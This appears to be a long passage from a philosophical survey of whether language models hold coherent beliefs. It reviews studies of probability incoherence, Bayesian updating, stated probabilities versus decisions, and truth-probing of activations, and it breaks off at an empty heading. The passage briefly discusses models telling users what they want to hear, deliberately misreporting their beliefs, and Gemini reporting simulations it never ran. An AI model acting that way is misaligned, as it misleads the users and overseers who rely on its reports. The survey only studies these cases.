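In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time across repeated tries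 and variations, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Small error rates can produce a fall this large. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each of four answers will get all four right only 88.5% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

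The exam measures correctness, and a model can be wrong without contradicting itself. It might give the same wrong number of mugs every time, or count the mugs correctly in one picture and miscount them in a different one. But answers that are all true can't contradict each other, so a model can have contradicted itself only in the sets of answers it failed. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore contradicted itself in at most about 8% of the sets. The true figure is probably lower, since 73% of all the wrong answers involved seeing something incorrectly.

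### Probabilities that don't add up

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the models of the time often broke the laws of probability in ways that resembled human mistakes. Newer models still do so, but to widely varying degrees.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to be in various ranges. They asked 14 such questions about each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with every question in a separate conversation. One especially incoherent set of answers included a probability of 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for one or the other, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Raising the first two by about 0.011 each and lowering the third by the same amount would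 remove the conflict.

Their measure of incoherence generalises this repair. It is the smallest amount by which the most-changed answer must move to make the whole set coherent, and it equals the profit per pound staked that a Dutch book would guarantee. The average was 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point, for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, and 0.2, or 20 points, for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

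GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, ahead of newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more coherent. But Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default setting for how much a model reasons before answering, and the ranking may partly reflect those settings.

Random sampling explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. The surrounding text had a much larger effect. Incoherence rose when the user added "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, and some irrelevant remarks increased it about tenfold. The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one conversation.

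Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about future events, such as whether a film will score 95% or higher on a review site. They tested three rules: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1, and an event should never be less probable than another that guarantees it. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B broke nearly every rule in more than half the scenarios. Within a single conversation, Gemini's rate of violations fell to 10%, and Gemma broke a rule in one scenario out of 30.

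Counting a model's violations can make it look worse than measuring their size does. GPT-OSS-120B was off by at least 0.1 percentage points for 48 of the 100 combinations of stock and date, but by one point or more for only six.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's answers can conflict even when they come from different instances in different conversations. If someone asks in one conversation how likely it is to rain, and in another how likely it is to rain and be cold, the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. If it is, either the underlying beliefs are incoherent or the answers don't report them faithfully. This reasoning assumes that a single believer gave both answers. If every instance had its own beliefs, the conflict would be more like a disagreement between two people.

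A model can give coherent answers within one conversation without having one stable opinion behind them. If it has just given rain a probability of 0.4, it can subtract to get 0.6 for no rain, whatever it would have answered in a fresh conversation. The improvement within a conversation therefore shows only that the model can make the two probabilities sum to 1 when its earlier answer is in view.

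Other tests check whether larger groups of answers are coherent. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* asks models for estimates about a whole population and about each of its parts. The estimate for the whole should equal the weighted average of the estimates for the parts, but often it doesn't. Combining the estimates for the parts was more accurate than asking about the whole directly. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even a model that passed every test on pairs of claims might be incoherent overall. Nadia's three beliefs about the corner shop are like this, since any two of them are consistent but all three together are not.

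A model's probabilities can also change when it has learned nothing new. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and could still see their earlier answers. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the probabilities shouldn't move in any predictable direction, but they drifted at first and then settled.

### Changing an answer in response to evidence

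Probability theory also governs how opinions should change. By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is eight times as likely on one hypothesis as on another should multiply the odds of the first against the second by eight.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this using the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text, rather than asking models for numbers. In one example, they compared how likely a model was to continue "My favourite author is" with "Jane Austen" and with "William Shakespeare", and measured how this changed after the speaker had expressed a preference for social observers. To find out how much it *should* have changed, they measured how likely the remark about social observers was after each author's name. Their *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the expected and actual changes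 over 6,460 such comparisons.

The coefficient was 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 0.74 for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and it generally rose with model size. But every model changed its probabilities too little. The Qwen model's average slope implies that when the odds should have increased eightfold, they increased only about 2.7-fold. Imran and colleagues tested only models that had not been trained as assistants, and none larger than about 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

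More recent results depend heavily on whether a model reasons before it answers. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds containing eight kinds of protein and six experiments for telling them apart. They gave the models all the relevant probabilities and the experimental results, then asked how likely each kind of protein was given those results. When the models had to answer immediately, they soon strayed far from the correct numbers. When they could reason first, recent models came very close, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as a perfect Bayesian. In a harder version, which no formula could solve, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run. Once it had a tool for running code, it wrote a working simulation and got nearly the right answer.

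The protein test mainly shows that models can carry out a calculation, since the questions supply all the numbers. Filbry and colleagues also used a guessing game about animals, where they compared the model with its own judgements, such as how likely a given animal is to swim. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, likewise compared models' updated probabilities with those implied by the models' own earlier judgements. Some ways of presenting the evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others led to updates more like rules of thumb. The rules of thumb often worked better in practice. Chen and colleagues infer that the models misjudged how evidence bears on hypotheses, so following those judgements strictly led to worse answers.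 Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The larger ones were better at accumulating evidence about a hidden pattern, but not reliably better at using the pattern to make predictions.

When new evidence contradicts what a person already believes, they have to give up some belief or reject the evidence. The standard logical theory of such changes, called AGM after its three founders, requires people to accept the new information, remain consistent, and otherwise change as little as possible. *AGM-Bench* applies these rules to seven models in 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models nearly always accepted the new information and avoided contradiction, but they regularly changed more than they needed to, including unrelated claims. After several revisions in a row, they also kept using information that a later message had withdrawn.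 Two models trained specially for reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions but got worse faster as the number of revisions grew.

So these models could restore consistency and still revise badly, as Nadia would if she learned that the shop was shut and stopped believing not only that it was open but also that it sells milk.

### Answers and decisions

Beliefs are supposed to guide action, so researchers have also compared the probabilities that models give with the choices they make. Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction implied by the probabilities they gave, and reported that the models' actions often did not match their confidence.

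Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for a more exact connection. They described patients to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation they asked the model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in another they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They assumed nothing about how bad the model considered each kind of mistake, because a cautious doctor and a bold one can agree on the probability and still act differently.

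Two conditions should hold whatever the model's priorities are. The first is that its decisions shouldn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones when it gives them the same probability of illness, if that probability reflects all its information about them. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decisions contained some information that the probabilities didn't. This extra information was modest for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, reducing the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% or 6% on average. For Llama 4 Scout, it reduced the error by 15%.

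The other condition is that a higher stated probability should make the model more inclined to treat the patient as ill. The results clearly met this condition in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly violated it in one, Llama with feverish children. The results in the other six were compatible with it.

A model's stated probability and its diagnosis might both be imperfect signs of one underlying state, even though its decisions contain information that the stated probability lacks. Suppose a thermometer and a nurse's hand both respond to a child's temperature, and each is slightly unreliable. Adding the nurse's judgement to the thermometer's reading will then give a better estimate than the reading alone, although there is only one temperature.

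### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder, who also worked on the medical study, tested this possibility directly. They suppose that a model has a single hidden degree of belief for each case, rather than treating any one of its answers as its belief, and ask how well that number predicts everything else.

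They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out which of the others are secretly werewolves, and considers whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about two versions of a social science experiment and considers which had the higher average result.

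For each case, Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions to the model separately. Three ask how likely the event is, as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 present four decision problems in three different ways. For instance, a question may tell the model:

- to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least a third;
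- that missing a case of the disease costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient; or
- that a bet pays two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

Anyone who simply wants the best average result should say yes to all three versions when the probability is above a third, and no when it is below. The other problems work the same way, with thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

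Smolin and Wilder then needed a rule that connects the hidden number, *z*, to each choice. Write the odds of any probability *x* as *x*/(1 − *x*), so that a probability of 0.75 has odds of 3. Their rule, known as a logistic link, is equivalent to:

odds of saying yes = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *t*)^*b*

The threshold *t* is the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. The exponent *b* is always positive and sets how sharply the choice depends on *z*. When *b* is large, the model nearly always says no below the threshold and yes above it, but when *b* is small, its choices are close to random. Each decision question has its own *t* and *b*, which are the same for every case in a domain. When the question asks for a numerical probability, the rule is that the answers scatter around *z*.

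The rule matters because a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour if the connection were complicated enough. For example, the digits of *z* could list the 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder allow only a smooth curve that rises with *z*, so the number has to behave like a degree of belief.

They estimated the thresholds and exponents from one group of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they worked out *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the three answers from the 13 decisions. To score a prediction, they took pairs of cases in which the model had given different answers and calculated the share of pairs that the prediction put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

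The most capable of the nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, generally scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B scored much lower. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, and replacing the simple curve with a more flexible one, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

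For the strong models, Smolin and Wilder could estimate the rule from two of the three ways of presenting a decision, or from two of the three domains, and still predict choices in the third very accurately. The weaker models' choices were much harder to predict without examples from the same presentation or domain.

A single question can also reveal most of the hidden number *z*. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive success that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers. For weak models, it was a much poorer guide. Once Smolin and Wilder took *z* into account, the strong models' decisions contained little further information about who was ill or who was a werewolf. This supports the idea that the gaps in the earlier medical study came partly from treating one imperfect answer as if it were the belief.

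### A model that gives 60% and refuses the bet

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a patient has kidney disease, but turns down a bet that wins two points if the patient has it and loses one point if not. At 60%, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so the model seems to contradict itself.

Smolin and Wilder's approach offers another explanation. In this invented example, the model's hidden number for the patient is 0.6, and *b* is 3 for every decision. Its threshold for accepting the bet is 0.75, although it should be a third. When instructed to screen anyone with at least a one-third chance of disease, the model has a threshold of 0.4, which is closer to a third. The odds for 0.6 are 1.5 and the odds for 0.75 are 3, so the odds that the model accepts the bet are (1.5 ÷ 3)³ = 0.125, a probability of about 11%. The same calculation for other patients and for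 the screening rule gives the following results.

| Hidden number | Average stated probability | Chance of accepting the bet | Chance of screening under the one-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.3% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 11% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 96% | over 99% |

For the middle patient, the model will usually state a probability near 60%, recommend screening and refuse the bet. An observer who knows the thresholds can predict all three answers from one number, even though, taken separately, they look as if they come from different opinions about the patient. But no threshold would fit if the model tended to accept the bet for the patient at 0.3 and refuse it for those at 0.6 and 0.9.

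Smolin and Wilder found shifts of this kind in real models. Weaker models' thresholds depended on how a question framed the decision, and were often higher for bets. The strongest models' thresholds were much closer to the ones the questions specified, and changed little with the framing. Smolin and Wilder don't take a position on whether the shifts are irrational, because a person who dislikes risk might also want better odds before betting.

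The invented model could also be described as having two beliefs. Moving the threshold from a third to 0.75 multiplies the threshold's odds by six. The model would make exactly the same choices if it kept the correct threshold but divided the odds of its belief by six whenever it faced a bet. Its degree of belief about the middle patient would then be 0.6 when it gave a probability and 0.2 when it considered a bet. One belief with a shifted threshold would produce the same data as two beliefs whose odds always differ by the same factor. The first description is simpler, but someone who thinks that minds are fragmented could defend the second.

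### The effect of reasoning already written

Each of the 16 questions includes an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering. Since the model draws its words at random, it may reason differently each time and reach a different conclusion about the same patient.

To measure this, Smolin and Wilder chose 30 cases in each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each one, without giving a number. They then continued each passage five times, each time asking for a probability. Each model therefore gave 25 answers per case, or 750 per domain.

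Answers that followed the same passage were more alike than answers that followed different ones. About half of the variation between answers to the same case was due to which passage the model had already written. Suppose the answers are 65%, 70% and 75% after one passage about a suspected werewolf, and 45%, 50% and 55% after another. Someone who saw the passages as well as the answers could tell that the model had reasoned its way to roughly 70% in one conversation and roughly 50% in the other, while someone who saw only the six numbers might think it had no settled view.

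In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked the model all 16 questions after each passage. Its answers after one passage helped predict its answers after a different one, so instances of the same model had a good deal in common. But predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when all the answers followed the same passage. So part of what the hidden number represents seems to belong to the model, and part to the particular instance.

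This also helps explain why models are more coherent within one conversation than across several, since answers in separate conversations may follow different lines of reasoning. But that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B gave nearly identical answers every time Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question, and its answers to different questions were still incoherent with one another. Smolin and Wilder also tested only two of their nine models with reasoning, neither of them the strongest.

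### Limits of the hidden number

A high prediction score depends partly on how much the cases differ. A frail 80-year-old and a healthy 25-year-old will probably get different answers to all 16 questions, and any number that separates the two patients will predict those answers well. The score is weaker evidence about borderline patients, for whom conflicting answers are most likely.

The method also can't detect a model that deliberately and consistently misreports its beliefs, a limitation that Yamin and colleagues warn applies to their own tests. If a model answered all 16 questions as though a player were innocent, the hidden number would be low, even if the model had worked out that the player was a werewolf. The model's answers also have no consequences, since they don't affect whether a patient gets tested or how many points anyone scores. Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions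 about yes-or-no questions and left longer tasks to future work. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the hidden number is a belief.

The most important limit for the question of coherence is that all 16 questions about a case concern the same event. The experiment can show that a model treats a patient as 60% likely to have kidney disease whether it is stating a probability, placing a bet or recommending a test. None of the questions covers how likely the patient is *not* to have the disease, so a model could get an excellent score with a hidden number of 0.6 for the disease and another of 0.6 for its absence. Yamin and colleagues found some evidence that a model can act on the probabilities it states even when those probabilities don't fit together. They asked for the probability of a disease, and then for its probability given each possible value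 of another fact about the patient, such as a symptom. The first number should be the weighted average of the others. The models typically departed from this rule much more than a simple statistical program did, and those whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily follow it well.

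## Does a system that contradicts itself have beliefs?

We can know how often a model contradicts itself without knowing what a contradiction shows about its mind. Suppose a biology student asks a language model whether whales have hair, and it answers that they have a little. In another conversation, a father says he told his daughter that whales have no hair at all and asks if that is right, and the same model says it is.

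### Six readings of one contradiction

There are at least six ways to describe what has happened.

| Reading | What is going on | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| No belief | The model produces likely text, and neither answer expresses an opinion about whales. | Its answers to related questions don't fit together, even within one conversation. |
| Unsettled belief | The model is somewhere between believing that whales have hair and not believing it. | It shows some signs of belief and lacks others, whatever the circumstances. |
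| Fragments | One believer has two bodies of belief, and the two prompts call up different ones. | Each kind of prompt reliably brings out its own set of answers, and each set is consistent. |
| Several believers | The student and the father are talking to different minds. | Each conversation is consistent, and nothing learned in one affects the other. |
| One belief, noisily expressed | The model has a middling degree of belief, which sometimes comes out as "yes" and sometimes as "no". | Answers vary when researchers repeat a prompt, and a single number predicts how often. |
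| Insincere answer | The model believes that whales have hair but tells the father what he wants to hear. | It relies on whales having hair once the father's opinion is no longer at stake. |

Researchers could begin by repeating both prompts many times. If the student and the father each get a mixture of answers in similar proportions, chance explains most of the conflict. If the student always hears that whales have hair and the father always hears that they don't, a difference between the prompts is responsible. Researchers could then delete the father's remark about his daughter and keep his question. If the model now gives the right answer, the remark made the difference, either because the model favors answers that please the user or because it treated what he said as evidence.

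Someone could choose between those explanations by continuing the father's conversation and asking for a museum label about the skin of newborn whales. The label might well mention hair if the model had only been trying to please him, but should leave it out if the model had believed him.

The disposition view suggests showing the model both answers to see if it gives one up. This test is weaker than it looks, because the instance that reads the two answers gave neither of them, so it could correct the contradiction without changing its mind.

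We may never be able to tell from a system's behaviour whether it is one believer with fragmented beliefs or several believers, because in both cases we would expect two sets of answers, each consistent in itself but in conflict with the other. The right description depends on what makes two answers come from the same believer. That question arises only if a program that predicts text can have beliefs.

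### Predicting text and aiming at truth

A library can hold one book that says whales have hair and another that says they don't without being irrational. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the idea that language models, like photocopiers and printing presses, only pass on what people have written. They answer the objection that models produce new sentences by arguing that even a new text may inherit its meaning from the human texts behind it. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further and argues that the outputs have no literal meaning, because meaning requires a kind of intention that models can't plausibly have. If that is right, a model that says whales have hair and later says they don't hasn't contradicted itself, though a reader can still learn something true from one of its answers.

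Murray Shanahan argues more simply that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, since all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), who quote this remark in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system reaches it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and keeping track of the truth helped them do so. Similarly, a model might keep track of the facts about whales because this helps it predict what people will write about them.

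Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a model may have no beliefs even if it contains a picture of the world. They call a person with contradictory beliefs *irrational* and a toaster *arational*, because no rule of rationality applies to a toaster. In their view, a model that has learned only to predict text is arational too.

Hofweber and colleagues rely on the truth standard, by which a false belief is defective just because it is false. The inner states of a text-predicting model, however, are there to help it predict the next word. If a simplified and inaccurate picture of the world does that best, the picture isn't defective. They conclude that these states aren't beliefs, since falsehood alone doesn't make them defective.

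There is also no reason for such a model to be consistent. It learns from the writings of people who disagree, whereas people learn from the world, which contains no contradictions. If half of those writers say that whales have hair and half say that they don't, a well-trained model will complete a sentence on the subject either way.

The comparison with evolution also causes trouble for this argument. If the standard for a state comes from what shaped it, the standard for human opinions should be reproductive success, and a comforting falsehood that led to more children would not be defective. One could answer that brains acquired the function of tracking the truth as a means to reproduction, but then training on text could give a network's states the same function as a means to prediction. Although the incoherence of the training text explains why a good predictor might write contradictory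 sentences, it doesn't explain why a state that tracked the truth would lack truth as its standard.

Most people use language models that companies have trained beyond text prediction, usually by methods such as having people rate a model's answers and adjusting it to earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues argue, the model's inner states acquire the function of being true and can become beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect, and so might training it on text that someone has chosen for its truth. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do. Inconsistent beliefs violate the standard of truth because they cannot all be true, and Joyce's accuracy argument extends the coherence requirement to credences.

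Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can reward only what they think is true. The father would probably have rated the answer he got highly. This training may therefore select for pleasing answers as well as true ones. Also, having a function is different from being under an obligation, as Papineau's comparison with aggressive hormones suggests. A state that training has shaped to be true can fail at its function, but showing that the model *ought* to be consistent requires a further argument.

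Even if the rule applies, it is hard to tell whether a contradiction breaks it. A model that has gone through both kinds of training is supposed to reproduce incoherent text and also to tell the truth. When it contradicts itself about whales, it may be failing to tell the truth or correctly reproducing incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish these cases by training new models on partly artificial text whose incoherence they can control. They report that the probabilities inside such a model appear to follow the degree of incoherence in its text, and take this as evidence that rules of rationality have some effect. A sceptic could reply that a pure predictor would show the same pattern.

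They also think that rules for changing one's mind don't yet apply to models, because models lack the kind of evidence people get from perception or from one another. This seems too strict. A user can tell a model about an event that happened after its training, and the model can use that information for the rest of the conversation. If people get evidence by talking to others, it is unclear why what the user says should not count as evidence for the model.

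### A credence from "yes" and "no"

To apply the laws of probability to a model, we need to know its credences. The probabilities that a model computes are for the next word, and the chance that "hair" comes next in a sentence about whales is not a degree of belief about whales. Hofweber and colleagues bridge the gap by asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and adding up the probabilities of all the ways in which it might agree, such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more". They do the same for the ways in which it might disagree, and ignore every other response:

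credence in *p* = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

Suppose a model is asked whether whales have hair, and it gives a total probability of 0.54 to assent, 0.18 to dissent and 0.28 to evasions such as "As an AI language model, I can't say". Excluding the evasions, its credence that whales have hair is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75. Asked whether whales do *not* have hair, it gives 0.28 to assent and 0.42 to dissent, so its credence that they don't is 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.42) = 0.40. The two credences add up to 1.15 rather than 1, so the model is incoherent.

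Hofweber and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that allows this result. They could have stipulated that agreeing with a claim's negation counts as disagreeing with the claim, but they regard this consistency as something a rational believer achieves. Their model can be incoherent, unlike an agent whose credences come from a representation theorem.

A drawback is that the formula measures how likely a model is to say "yes", which may differ from how confident it is. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models switch almost abruptly from "no" to "yes" at a threshold. If models answer plain questions the same way, a model whose degree of belief is 0.6 will say "yes" almost every time, and the formula will give it a credence near 1.

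The formula also depends on asking one neutral question, and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" will change if the father's remark comes first. A defender could say that each instance has its own credences, or that only the neutral question reveals the model's real credences. The formula gives no basis for choosing between these answers.

### Interpreting what a model does

Interpretationists ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict what it does, so they needn't ask what its training was for. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply this test to instances of a model, because the model as a whole behaves too differently from one conversation to the next. They suggest that instances generally want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that the prompt can give them further goals.

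On this account, the student and the father have talked to two different believers, neither of which has contradicted itself. So contradictions between conversations don't show that the model's instances have no beliefs, even if they show that the model itself has none.

An interpreter who assigned every sentence to a separate believer would never find a contradiction. The approach, as Beckmann and Butlin describe it, rules this out by requiring that the beliefs be fairly simple and that the interpreter not divide the system too finely. A believer that lasted for one sentence would do nothing else for its beliefs to predict. An instance does much more, so if it has told the student that whales have hair, we can predict what it will say about dolphins, mammals in general and her essay.

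Beckmann and Butlin mention Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) among the philosophers who argue from the usefulness of such predictions that language models really have mental states. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, is more cautious and attributes *quasi-beliefs* to them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition, which says that a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term, because most philosophers doubt that the right behaviour is enough for belief. He adds that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some.

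Congdon objects that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. If a user tells the model to play a villain, it will immediately seem to believe the opposite of what it seemed to believe before. Congdon concludes that these quasi-beliefs are predictions about what fits the context rather than psychological states.

An actor's lines also change with the part, but we don't infer that she has no beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study by Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) in which models played historical figures convincingly while their inner representations of what is true stayed largely the same. A prompt can therefore reverse what a model says without reversing everything that might count as its beliefs. Congdon's objection is more serious for anyone who judges a model's beliefs only by what it says in character.

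Behaviour is better evidence of belief when a system does more than answer questions. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss *language agents*, which combine a language model with a memory file and a program for making plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. All those conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party.

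Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent's beliefs are the sentences in its memory file. This is close to the stored-sentence model of belief, and it makes contradictions easy to imagine. If the file contained both "The party starts at five" and "The party starts at seven", the time on the agent's invitations would depend on which sentence the program retrieved. A guest could still predict much of what the agent would do, because both sentences fit its goal of holding a party.

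Most of the theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider allow these agents to have beliefs. But on Schwitzgebel's theory, full belief also involves tendencies to have certain conscious experiences. If artificial systems can't be conscious, they are borderline believers at best, even if they never contradict themselves. So it could be unsettled whether a machine believes something, either because its behaviour conflicts or because it has no conscious experiences.

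### Looking for coherent opinions inside a network

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for inner representations of the world and dispositions to act. Researchers can examine the representations directly, because they have access to every number a network computes. As the network processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small separate program that receives only the activations and reports whether the network represents the sentence as true.

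Herrmann and Levinstein prefer this approach partly because betting is a poor test of a model that can't collect its winnings. They propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief:

- *Accuracy.* The representation should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know, such as the capital of France. Open questions in economics don't count.
- *Coherence.* It should come close to obeying logic and probability theory, and it should give the same verdict on "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". It should also cover combinations of sentences, such as two claims joined by "and".
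- *Uniformity.* The same way of reading the activations should work for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose researchers alter the activations so that "Umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was using the representation.

All four standards are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets them. The uniformity standard mainly helps researchers, who could not find a model's opinions if the network stored each one differently. A network that failed this standard might still track the truth of each claim separately.

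Accuracy alone can be misleading. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified more than 80% of simple factual claims correctly. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

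Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, began with coherence instead. They wanted to find out what a model knows without telling the probe any of the right answers, so they searched the network for something that behaves as opinions should. The method has four steps:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
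2. Run both versions through the network and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising the last word.
4. Look for a *direction* in the activations, a weighted sum of the numbers, that turns the two versions into probabilities *a* and *b* with the lowest possible penalty.

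The penalty for each question is (*a* + *b* − 1)² plus the square of the smaller probability, where *a* and *b* are the probabilities the probe gives to "Yes" and "No". The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 give a penalty of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the second part, the probe could avoid any penalty by giving 0.5 to both answers on every question. The second part makes the penalty for doing this 0.25 per question.

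On ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, and the models' own answers averaged 67.2%. Burns and colleagues used the correct answers only to score the results and to decide which end of each direction meant "true". They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions first. This didn't mislead most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Something in the network still distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the model's own answers had become less reliable. Such evidence could support the view that the model gave the father an answer it didn't believe.

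But many things besides knowledge satisfy the same condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any feature that divides questions into two groups can achieve a perfect score. For example, the probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the penalty is zero, although the answers have nothing to do with cats.

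The theorem doesn't show that a search will find such a feature, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes no longer did better than chance at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and many had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt reported what someone called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned Alice's opinion.

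*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces this failure to the assumption that, once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining feature is knowledge. That feature may be something else.

Alice's case matters most for the theory of belief, because her opinions about the reviews are as coherent as anyone's. The same is true of the things that most Westerners believe, which Herrmann and Levinstein give as another example. So we can't tell from coherence alone whose opinion a network is representing. This doesn't refute the conformity view, which holds that coherence is necessary for belief but not that it is sufficient. But we have to rely largely on accuracy and use to pick out the model's own beliefs.

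Searching for coherence also limits what a successful search can prove. If researchers choose a direction because it gives a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, they can't then cite those sums as evidence that the model is coherent. They would have to test the direction on new sentences and on relations that the search ignored, such as the one between a conjunction and its parts. If the test fails, the model may be incoherent or the probe may be bad. Smolin and Wilder recommend their behavioural method as a complement to such searches because it specifies what an inner belief would have to explain.

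### Which believer gave the answer?

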